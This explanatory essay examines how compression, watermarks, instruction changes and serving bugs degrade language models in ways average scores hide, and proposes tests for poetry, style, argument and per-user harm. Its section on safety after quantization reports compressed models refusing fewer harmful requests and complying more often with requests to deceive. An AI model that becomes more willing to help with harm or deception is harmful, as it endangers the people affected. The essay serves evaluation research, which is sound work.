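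Wu and colleagues measured stereotyping with WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun such as "he" or "she" could refer to people in different occupations. The bias score is the share of items on which the model favors the stereotyped reading. When they stored the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in 3 bits using OmniQuant, this share rose by about 6 points for men and fell by about 4 points for women, while the overall score hardly moved. Deleting 15% of the model's layers had a similar effect, with a rise of about 7 points for men and a fall of about 9 for women.

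The shifts offset each other in the average, but both are uncertain. Under one of the pruning methods, the 95% confidence interval for the overall change ran from −9.1 to +4.2 points, and an interval based on only the male or only the female items would be wider. If the intervals under OmniQuant are similar, chance could account for shifts of 6 and 4 points. Wu and colleagues saw opposing shifts under several other settings, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although all the settings used the same sentences.

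The groups in this test are the people a text describes, who may never use the model. A developer who compared satisfaction between male and female users would miss this harm, because a recruiter might be happy with a summary that assumes the engineer is a man.

Scores for single occupations and identities changed much more. Under the same pruning method, stereotyped answers about secretaries fell by 53.1 points (interval −77.7 to −14.1), while the overall score fell by 2.2. On another benchmark, BBQ, removing 10% of Qwen-3-8B's layers raised stereotyped answers about people with Down's syndrome by 37.5 points. The interval for that estimate is −17.3 to +74.4, which is compatible with a large increase, no change or a moderate decrease. These are also the most extreme of many noisy estimates, so they probably exaggerate the true changes.

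Wu and colleagues also tested which facts a model loses when it is compressed, using PopQA, a set of questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. In nearly all combinations of model and method, the compressed model lost a larger share of its correct answers about famous subjects than about obscure ones, even though obscure facts appear less often in training data. For example, if accuracy fell from 50% to 40% on famous subjects and from 20% to 18% on obscure ones, the model would still do best on famous subjects, but it would have lost a fifth of its correct answers about them and only a tenth of its correct answers about obscure ones. The pattern was weak under 4-bit quantization, where the share of correct answers kept in each group was within 5.3 percentage points of the overall share. It was strongest under a kind of pruning that deletes a fixed number of weights from every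 small block, where the share kept was 23 to 40 points higher for obscure subjects than overall.

Perhaps many of the correct answers about obscure subjects were guesses. A person's name often suggests a nationality, so a model can guess the nationality without having stored it. Whatever the reason, a developer who tested only obscure facts to protect users with unusual interests would have underestimated the damage. Testing only famous facts isn't safe either, because the order of the losses was less consistent on a second benchmark, Head-to-Tail.

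Even mild compression led to wrong answers on 22% to 35% of the PopQA questions that the original model had answered correctly, although overall accuracy hardly fell. Users would have had little warning, because the models' median confidence in these newly wrong answers was still about 0.4 to 0.6 under mild to moderate compression. Wu and colleagues had adjusted the confidence scale to match how often the answers were right.

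### Safety behavior after quantization

Companies train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons, but ordinary quality tests include few of these. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether steady quality scores could justify skipping separate safety tests. The study covers 51 combinations of a model and a storage format, from six models with at most about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, quality stayed within 2 points of the original, or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Those falls ranged from 12 to 68 points.

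The largest drop in refusals, 68.2 points, occurred in Llama 3.2 1B after 4-bit quantization with the GPTQ method. The model's BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference text, rose by 8.5 points. A small model is unlikely to write better after losing most of its numerical precision, so the rise may reflect how BERTScore works more than any improvement in the model. In a more ordinary case, GPTQ lowered Mistral 7B's BERTScore by 0.3 points and its refusal rate by 12.3.

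The compression method seems to matter as much as the degree of compression. Seven of the nine dangerous combinations used GPTQ or AWQ, two common 4-bit methods, although only 11 combinations used either one. The other two used GGUF, another common format, at about 2 and 3 bits. None of the 22 GGUF combinations at roughly 4 to 8 bits was dangerous, although Kadadekar rejected one of them after further safety checks.

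An AI judge, Gemma 3 12B, classified which answers were refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled 11,470 items, and its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them. All nine combinations remained in the dangerous category under the second set of labels. No people checked the labels.

Kadadekar also reports that all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure changed direction between models, so that quality and safety rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. This is not very surprising, because a pairing with no real relationship would still have a positive correlation in some of the six models and a negative one in others about 97% of the time. Still, nobody can infer safety from these quality scores.

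*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B after compressing it to 4 bits, using 300 items from each of several benchmarks. The model's truthfulness score rose by 0.4 points, and its score for following explicit instructions fell by 1 point. But it complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive, up from 42.7% before compression. The 95% interval for that increase is roughly 3 to 19 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. Compliance with other harmful requests rose by 4.3 points, which could be chance. The success rate on prompts from real users fell by 8.3 points. A developer who ran only the truthfulness and instruction-following tests would have reported no loss, although the model had probably become worse at everyday requests as well as more willing to deceive.

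After compression to 4 bits, a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored almost 3 points higher on a multiple-choice truthfulness test. But when it wrote its own answers to a set of harmful requests, Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of them as incoherent because they were so repetitive. The truthfulness test can't detect this problem because it only compares the probabilities that a model assigns to ready-made answers.

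The apparent loss of safety in this small model should also be interpreted cautiously. The AI judge rated 77.6% of its answers to harmful requests as compliant, up from 56.7%. Since 42% of the answers were incoherent, at least 19% of all answers must have been incoherent but rated compliant. An answer that repeats itself without refusing would probably not help someone commit a crime.

Language is one of the few traits in these studies that identifies a group of users. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested models with 7 or 8 billion weights in English, Korean and Arabic and found that quantization weakened safety most in languages other than English. Someone who writes in Korean may therefore get a less safe model than the developer's English tests suggest.

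Al Hakim and colleagues also found changes in bias that nearly cancelled out in the average. They used CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model favors the more stereotyped sentence in a pair, with an ideal score of 50%. The quantization method SmoothQuant moved Gemma-7B's English score 4.5 points closer to 50% and its French score 3.9 points further away, so the average distance from 50% barely changed. This was the most extreme of 15 combinations of model and method, and most of the others changed either score by less than 2 points. They propose finding the weights that matter most for fairness and safety and storing only those at full precision, which they report largely prevents the damage.

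All of these models have 9 billion weights or fewer, far fewer than the models behind the leading commercial services. Larger models may lose less when compressed, so the studies don't show that compression has made any commercial model worse. They are still a reason to test a compressed commercial model's refusals and its behavior in other languages.

### A length limit in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool that uses its models to write and edit software. In April 2026, after a month of complaints that its answers had become worse, Anthropic traced the problem to three separate changes.

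An instruction meant to make Anthropic's new Opus 4.7 model less wordy limited it to 25 words between steps and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. The instruction passed the evaluations Anthropic had chosen and went live on April 16 after several weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the tool's standing instructions one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. They found that the instruction caused a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

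Anthropic didn't name the evaluation, give its size, or say whether 3% meant percentage points. One drop among many evaluations could be chance. A similar drop in two models makes that less likely, though the models are closely related and were probably run on the same test. The company also says that the limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions, so testing it alone might have missed the problem.

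The other two changes hurt users in different ways:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, because long delays sometimes made the tool appear frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly less capable answers and much shorter waits on most tasks. So the company knew about a small loss but misjudged how much users would mind it, and it reversed the change on April 7.
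- On March 26, it released an update that was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen again at every turn for the rest of the session, which left the model forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by staff all missed it, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle and partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

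Each change affected different traffic at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline and was at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025, when bugs affected only some users' requests. In its account of the 2026 case, Anthropic doesn't say how many people were affected or how much worse their results were, so readers can't tell from it how large a loss the first evaluations missed.

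### GPT-5.2 and writing

At a public meeting for developers in January 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was harder to read than that of GPT-4.5, a model from the previous year. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that focusing on one thing sometimes meant neglecting another.

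OpenAI had promoted GPT-5.2 mainly for spreadsheets, presentations and code. There is no sign that it had measured creative or everyday writing and reported no loss, unlike the case of the length limit, where a test had found no problem. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 also differ in many ways, so nobody outside OpenAI can trace the decline to a particular change in training. Still, the case shows that a company can improve a model on the tasks it cares about most while writing gets worse, and that it may learn of the loss from its users.

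Public votes support the complaint. Arena (2026), a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one, publishes a separate ranking for creative writing. On November 22, 2026, it placed GPT-4.5 71st out of 425 models, GPT-5.1 83rd and GPT-5.2 145th. Small differences in score become large differences in rank when many models score similarly, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both ran at a high reasoning setting that many ChatGPT users wouldn't have chosen. GPT-5, which came before GPT-5.1, ranked 163rd, so OpenAI's models had already declined at writing once, and recovered much of the loss, before GPT-5.2.

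Whether later models recovered is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a model released that March, says the model is a stronger writing partner than its predecessor. The company reported measured reductions in error rates for factual accuracy, but for writing it printed two short poems about a retiring Philadelphia mailman, one from each model, and explained why it preferred the new one. The newer poem has more concrete detail, but a single pair chosen by the company selling the model is weak evidence about poetry in general. The announcement also acknowledges that problems with tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

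The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reports that GPT-5.3 Instant was better on average than GPT-5.1 Instant at catching disallowed content, but that OpenAI's safety documentation also showed some trade-offs.

Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports that OpenAI later updated that model too, describing it as easier to read and more natural in everyday conversation. The company also announced that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT on June 27, which made it harder for users to compare the new models with the one they had preferred. OpenAI had not regained a place among the leaders in creative writing by November, when models from Anthropic, Google and Meta filled the top 15 places in Arena's ranking. Its models may still have recovered to GPT-4.5's level, since GPT-4.5 itself was far below 15th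 by then.

### How each loss escaped notice

Most of these cases fit one of four explanations for why the loss went unseen:

| Why the loss went unseen | Cases |
|---|---|
| The test left the affected tasks or users out | Refusals, when a developer checks only quality; Korean and Arabic, when safety tests are in English; the length limit in Claude Code, under the first set of evaluations; Claude Code sessions resumed after an hour |
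| The test had too little data on them | Possible losses in military science with GPT-5.5; a possible rise in stereotypes about people with Down's syndrome after pruning |
| The measure could not detect the loss | Incoherent answers from Qwen3-1.7B, under multiple choice |
| Only the averaging hid it | Questions that regressed between GPT versions; opposite shifts in stereotypes for men and women, and in English and French |

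GPT-5.2's writing could fit the first row or the third, because OpenAI may not have tested everyday prose, or may have used benchmarks that couldn't detect what readers disliked. The change to Claude Code's reasoning effort doesn't fit any row, because Anthropic saw the loss and accepted it.

The cases in the last row are the easiest to catch because the losses were already in the evaluation results. A developer could find them by breaking down those results, without writing new prompts.

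## Choosing tests for poetry, style and argument

Breaking down existing results can reveal a harm only if the evaluation included the affected task and graded the quality that declined. An intervention may damage poetry, literary style and extended argument in different ways, so each needs its own test.

### Poetry and the words that fit

Rhyme and meter leave few acceptable words at some points in a line, so a small shift in probability can matter a great deal there. Take an invented couplet:

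> The kettle ticked; the snow came down all night,
> And in the morning every field was white.

Suppose the model gives "white" a probability of 0.95 and "still" 0.05 for the last word. Either word would work in a prose description of a snowfall, but here "still" breaks the rhyme, even though it fits the sense and the meter.

A green-list watermark can make that mistake more common. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) includes examples in which half the vocabulary is green and every green word's score rises by 2, which multiplies its odds against a red word by about 7.4. At that setting, the probability of "still" rises to 28% if "still" is green and "white" is red, falls to 0.7% in the reverse case, and stays at 5% if both words are the same color. The four color combinations are about equally likely, so the average probability rises from 5% to 9.7%. If each of a sonnet's seven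 rhyming pairs succeeds or fails independently, the share of sonnets with every rhyme intact falls from 70% to 49%.

The danger is greatest where few words fit but none is almost certain to be chosen, since a watermark can barely change a near-certain choice. A non-distortionary watermark such as SynthID-Text would leave the average risk of the bad word at 5%. *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a similar two-word example to argue that such watermarks can still differ in their risk of producing the bad word. Since their average risk is the same by definition, they can differ only in how much the risk varies from one key to another.

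Choosing one token at a time makes the problem worse. Le and colleagues point out that a sentence can have several good translations even though few continuations remain once the first half is written. Likewise, a poet could have ended the first line on a different word. Their watermark chooses among whole sentences, which preserves some of that freedom. A model that drafts a poem before answering might repair a broken rhyme, so results for models that don't draft may not apply to it.

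Poems also depend on unexpected words. An intervention that spreads probability more evenly across words makes missed rhymes more likely, while one that concentrates it on the most likely words removes the unexpected ones. Further training could therefore improve a model's rhymes but make its images duller, and a single poetry score might not change.

The effect on rhyme is still a conjecture. Le and colleagues tested translation, summaries and code, and the compression studies described earlier didn't score rhyme or meter. The closest experiments on watermarks used stories, and their results conflict. In *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025), GPT-4's scores for open-ended writing, including stories, fell by an average of 13.3% under one watermarking scheme and 15.8% under another. But Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *MarkMyWords*, found that a well-tuned green-list watermark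 caused no perceivable loss of quality in prose but a noticeable loss in code. Stories made up 96 of their 296 main tasks, and the quality score was the mean of all the ratings, so a loss confined to stories would have looked only about a third as large.

*Look It Up* (2026) reports that an AI judge slightly preferred watermarked reviews and social media posts to unwatermarked ones. But the watermarked texts always used the highest-scoring token, while the unwatermarked texts came from ordinary random sampling, so the result can't separate the effect of the watermark from that of the sampling method.

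### Style and the pull of the typical

An author's voice comes partly from choices that most writers wouldn't make, and preference training tends to remove such choices. In this stage of post-training, people compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If people tend to prefer familiar wording, the model learns to favor it even where a less familiar answer is just as good.

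Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and derive its effect. They assume that people's reward for an answer equals its true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of the probability that the base model, the model before post-training, gives it. Preference training also usually penalizes a model for straying from its starting point, with a strength β. Among equally useful answers, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to:

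(base model's probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. Suppose two descriptions of a house are equally good, and the base model writes "The house smelled of dust" 15 times as often as "The house smelled of pennies". If γ is 2, the ratio becomes 225 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another (both ±0.07). However, equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear answers may also be more probable, so part of this apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity.

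The same researchers had Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion weights, continue the same poems many times at each stage of its training. They measured diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between the poems' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Diversity was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, and 10.8% after preference training. Each of the two later stages roughly halved diversity, so both contributed to the loss. Some of the base model's diversity may have come from poems that drifted off topic.

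Other work suggests that post-training can reduce diversity but doesn't always do so. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, devised a Creativity Index, which is higher when fewer of a text's phrases already appear on the web. Preference training lowered it by an average of 30.1%, and the drop was larger for exact wording than for meaning. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models that should have picked evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the model's top choice was over a million times more likely than an alternative, a gap too large for a higher temperature to close. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity, and that some models' outputs are more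 varied than the text they should match.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent warning about sameness in models' answers. The researchers collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8, whereas randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They didn't isolate a cause.

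In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that this comparison exaggerates the problem. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so even those with different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Some convergence remained, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. People might do the same, since the metaphor is ancient. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

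Diversity is also different from voice, because a model could write every poem in one highly distinctive voice. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) tested voice more closely by having 28 trained writers and three language models write short passages in the manner of 50 acclaimed authors. When the models had only sample excerpts and a description of the style, expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons. After GPT-4o was further trained on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time.

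The original weakness was therefore not a fixed limit of the model. But the extra training also supplied far more of each author's prose, so the experiment doesn't show that preference training had suppressed the voice. The evidence that reasoning-focused training harms style is even weaker. OpenAI's admission about GPT-5.2's prose is consistent with that claim, but nobody ran a controlled comparison.

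### Argument and the broken step

An argument can fail at one step while every sentence stays fluent. For example, an essayist might write, "None of the ten towns that banned cars lost any shops, so a ban need not ruin trade." If "cannot" replaces "need not", the sentence reads just as smoothly, but the conclusion no longer follows, because an eleventh town might fare worse. Later paragraphs may then build on the stronger claim.

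A long argument has many steps where an error can occur. If each of 20 steps is sound 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the whole argument is sound 82% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 67%.

Researchers have seen a similar failure in code. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) describes a green-list watermark that favored "mean" over "sum" and so produced an incorrect program. *WatME* (2023) found that traditional watermarks considerably weakened logical reasoning and the recall of facts. Both studies concern older watermarks that distort the output. Interventions may break extended arguments in prose in the same way, but this is still a conjecture.

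Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that compression harms vague or subjective requests, which might include requests to argue a case, more than explicit instructions. Their main 4-bit result fits this, since success fell much further on real users' prompts than on explicit instructions, but their other results don't. With the AWQ method, success fell 5.7 points on explicit instructions and 3.7 on real users' prompts, and with 8-bit storage it fell 3.0 and 3.3 points respectively. Each test had only 300 items, so chance could explain differences this small.

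### What fluency scores miss

Evaluations of interventions often grade fluency alone. *dgMARK* (2026), which presents a watermark, has GPT-4o-mini rate only linguistic quality, on criteria such as how natural the text sounds. That is a sensible way to check whether readers might notice the watermark, but such a judge could miss all three kinds of loss:

| Task | Before | After | Likely fluency verdict |
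|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | "every field was white" | "every field was still" | No change, since both sentences sound natural |
| Style | "The house smelled of pennies" | "The house smelled of dust" | No change or a gain, since "dust" is the usual word |
| Argument | "a ban need not ruin trade" | "a ban cannot ruin trade" | No change, since both clauses are grammatical |

Perplexity has the same weakness, since replacing "pennies" with the more predictable "dust" would normally improve the score. Piet and colleagues rejected it as a measure of quality because it favors repetitive text. *CoheMark* (2025) reports that perplexity and a GPT-4o judge gave conflicting results on watermarked text.

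Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of 200 short stories, half of them by people and half by recent models. Perplexity never correlated more strongly than −0.23 with any of the 11 human ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The Creativity Index correlated at only 0.07 with human ratings of creativity. It may still detect that a model's phrasing has become more derivative, but developers can't use it to determine whether readers will find the stories less creative.

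Rhyme and meter are easier to check. A program can look up the last word of each line in a pronouncing dictionary, compare the sounds from the last stressed vowel onward, and compare the pattern of stresses with the one the form requires. This takes so little compute that it can be run on every poem, and it would catch "still". It doesn't measure any other quality of the poem, so doggerel can get full marks. It will also sometimes reject half-rhymes, regional pronunciations and deliberate irregularities, so it suits only prompts that demand a strict form.

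### Whose judgment to trust

When a program can't check the answers, someone has to read them, and the choice of reader can reverse the result. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, 131 college-educated lay judges consistently preferred the AI passages, including those the experts had mostly rejected. The lay judges tended to explain their choices by flow, clarity and organization, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. A lay panel might therefore welcome an intervention that flattens style, which matters more for a tool sold to novelists than for one that drafts emails.

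AI judges cost less than expert readers but have often agreed poorly with them. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested AI judges on WritingPreferenceBench, a set of paired pieces that includes poetry, fiction and humor. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes how the benchmark's compilers matched the pieces in each pair for length and removed grammatical and factual errors, so that fluency wouldn't determine which piece was preferred. Eleven professional evaluators scored the pieces for creativity, style and emotional resonance after eight hours of joint training. General-purpose language models picked the experts' favorite 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of them reached 68.7% in English. Reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, averaged 58.2%, and the best reached 81.8% in English. Reasoning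 ability made practically no difference.

These pairs were also easier to judge than many that a developer would face. The benchmark kept a pair only if at least two of three evaluators agreed and the scores were at least a point apart on a scale from 0 to 3. A model's answers before and after an intervention will often be nearly equal in quality. Jiang and colleagues found that the ratings of AI judges and reward models tracked human ratings less well when answers were close in quality, and also when people disagreed with one another.

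Some AI judges give such high scores that the scores can't rise when the writing improves and are unlikely to fall when it gets worse. The large open model that Tutone and colleagues used as a judge gave every AI-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity, originality and fluency. Human raters gave the same stories an average of 3.27 for creativity, about the same as they gave human-written stories. On the human-written stories, the judge's scores for surprise had almost no correlation with human scores (0.01). Judges can also be too strict. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), AI judges recognized only 3 of 150 creative plots as creative.

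Model judges have done better elsewhere. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two open models agreed with experts more closely than crowd workers did on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries, though not on fluency. In *LitBench* (2025), which uses pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, small and open judges did badly, but some leading commercial models were competitive with judges trained for the task. Many of the judges in these studies are now old, and newer ones may do better. A developer should test a judge on the task it will be used for instead of relying on its record with summaries.

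Experts disagree too. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers of 30 Korean essays agreed more closely on total scores than on creativity or natural phrasing. Several experts should therefore read each pair, and the developer should keep each expert's vote as well as the majority verdict.

Raters also shouldn't know which version produced a text, or have to guess before scoring it whether a person wrote it. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), participants who weren't told who or what wrote a poem identified its source correctly only 47.3% of the time. Yet they rated poems they believed to be human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they attributed to AI.

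### Measuring variety

To detect a loss of variety, the developer has to request the same poem or story repeatedly from each version of the model and compare the answers within each set. The unmodified model provides the baseline that the studies of sameness lacked. If its answers to a prompt have an average similarity of 0.75 and the new version's have 0.85, the shared topic can't explain the rise. A change in length might explain it, so the developer should give both versions the same target length.

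Similarity scores should be checked against what the answers say. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several rewordings of a prompt, such as asking the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery, made answers more varied on their embedding measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and many more answers became impossible to classify. Counting the central images or plots, by hand or with a model whose labels someone has checked, helps distinguish new ideas from new phrasing. People can also rate how different two answers are. Zhang and colleagues' raters agreed well about stories and jokes but only moderately about poems.

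The wording of the prompt also affects how much variety a test finds. When Zhang and colleagues asked Tulu 3 for several poems with a probability for each, diversity recovered from 10.8% to about 30%. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts or sampling were not enough to restore variety. It also notes that less variety can be an advantage in code, where models more often produced efficient solutions. A test should therefore use the plain requests that most users type, and treat a loss of variety as harm only where users benefit from a choice.

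### A small test set

A workable set might contain 60 prompts, 20 for each task:

| Task | Prompts | Automatic check | Question for experts | Planted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 10 in strict forms, 10 in free verse | Rhyme and meter in the strict forms | Which is the better poem? | A near-synonym that breaks a rhyme, or a cliché in place of an image |
| Style | 10 in the voice of supplied excerpts, 10 with no set voice | Share of phrases already on the web | Which is closer to the excerpts, or has the more distinctive voice? | Common words in place of unusual ones |
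| Argument | 10 from given premises, 10 on open questions | Whether the answer reaches the conclusion the premises support, where there is only one | Which argument is sounder, and where does each first go wrong? | "Cannot" in place of "need not" |

Each version answers every prompt ten times. The old version then answers every prompt another ten times with new sampling seeds, as a baseline for differences due to chance. All 1,800 answers go through the automatic checks and the comparison of variety. For the experts, the developer randomly draws two pairs per prompt, each with one old and one new answer, and shuffles the order within each pair. The experts for the argument prompts should know the subject, since a novelist may not spot a false inference about trade.

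The set also needs pairs with planted losses, in which someone has deliberately damaged one of two otherwise identical answers. Ten of these per task would bring the total to 150 pairs. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for a batch of ten quality comparisons. At that rate, having three experts judge all 150 pairs would cost $3,375.

Before anyone sees an answer from the new version, the developer should write down the prompts, the sampling settings, the main measure for each task and the largest loss it would treat as negligible. It should also specify how to count ties, refusals and unfinished answers. Otherwise, the developer could explain away bad results by calling the prompts unrepresentative or deciding that fluency was a fairer measure. People who have not worked on the intervention should write the prompts. The scores for the three tasks should stay separate, because averaging them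 would bring back dilution and cancellation.

A set this small can reveal only large losses. The planted pairs test whether the experts can recognize the kind of damage in question. If they pick the intact argument only about half the time, a tie between the old and new versions is almost no evidence about the quality of argument. The same pairs can also test an AI judge, which should replace the experts only on tasks where it reliably finds the planted loss.

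## Checking for harm that falls on particular users

On August 5, 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. These servers were configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and gave worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the company balanced traffic between servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

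The routing was also "sticky," so if the wrong server answered someone's first request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. Some people therefore got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing, and Anthropic received contradictory reports.

The choice of test prompts, which matters so much for poetry or argument, would not have helped here, because the same question could get a good or a bad answer depending on the server. Prompt-based tests usually score each answer separately, as if it were worth the same to every reader. This scoring misses harm that builds up when failures keep reaching the same person, as well as answers that suit one reader but endanger another.

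### From requests to users

Misrouting 0.8% of requests hardly changes average quality. Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the answers to misrouted requests were, but if each lost 20 points out of 100, the mean score over all Sonnet 4 requests would fall by only 0.16 points.

The rate also leaves open how many people had a bad week. Suppose that 1,000 users each send 100 requests in a week, in ten conversations of ten requests, and that 0.8% of all requests go wrong:

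| How the failures fall | Users with at least one bad answer | Bad answers per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| On each request independently | 55% | 1.4 on average |
| On whole conversations | 7.7% | Usually 10 |
| On the same users all week | 0.8% | 100 |

The first figure is 1 − 0.992^100, the probability that at least one of a user's 100 requests fails. The second is 1 − 0.992^10, because each user has only ten conversations that could go wrong. All three rows have the same request-level failure rate and average quality. In the first row, most affected users would just ask again. In the last row, the product is useless all week for eight people, and the other 992 would report no problems.

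The share of users affected at least once is therefore a poor measure of severity, since it falls as the harm becomes more concentrated. Anthropic's 30% could be mostly people who got a single poor answer, or could include many who lost whole afternoons of work. Counting failures per user would distinguish these cases. In the example, the share of users with at least ten bad answers is almost zero in the first row, 7.7% in the second and 0.8% in the third.

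Live experiments can miss this kind of harm if the developer randomly assigns requests, rather than users, to versions. Google assigned queries in its test of the Gemini watermark, so a regular user would have received a mixture of watermarked and unwatermarked answers. This works well for comparing single answers, but it can't show how someone is affected by getting the new version every time. A poet, for example, might realize after three weeks that all the drafts sound alike. To detect such effects, the developer has to assign each user to one version and keep them on it.

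Two more bugs made the problem at Anthropic harder to diagnose. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and the other could make the software discard the most probable next token. Misrouting also varied by where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

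Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. This should catch faults that exist only on those systems. But if every test prompt opens a new conversation, the tests will estimate the 0.8% and won't detect the stickiness. Some test accounts need to hold long conversations with follow-up questions, as customers do.

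### The same answer for different readers

If a healthy 27-year-old runner with a supportive family asks "How can I get in shape for a big event?", advice to eat slightly less and exercise more is a reasonable answer. The same advice could be dangerous for an isolated 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Safe for Whom?* to introduce an experiment on how much a user's circumstances change the safety of an answer.

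They prepared 48 questions about health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts but free of personal details, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, each described by 14 facts such as income and debt. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for particular clients. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

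| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 2.9 | 3.0 |

For highly vulnerable clients, the rating of the same answers fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". An average of the financial scores could hide this drop, because higher scores for less vulnerable users would offset it. If 70% of users had low vulnerability and 30% had high vulnerability, the average would be 4.8, the same score the judge gave without any information about the user.

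The drop of two points may overstate how bad the answers were. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the judge against human experts. They also told it to consider how severe any harm would be, so a profile full of misfortunes could lower an answer's score even if no one could have written a better answer without knowing who had asked. A simple control would be to attach a profile whose troubles are unrelated to the question and see whether the score still falls.

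Someone testing an intervention can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing the old and new versions' answers for the same profile, because a harsh judge would be harsh on both. For example, a new length limit might remove a sentence telling people with a history of eating disorders to see a doctor before dieting. A judge with no profile might call both versions safe, while a judge given the 17-year-old's profile could recognize that the shorter one was worse.

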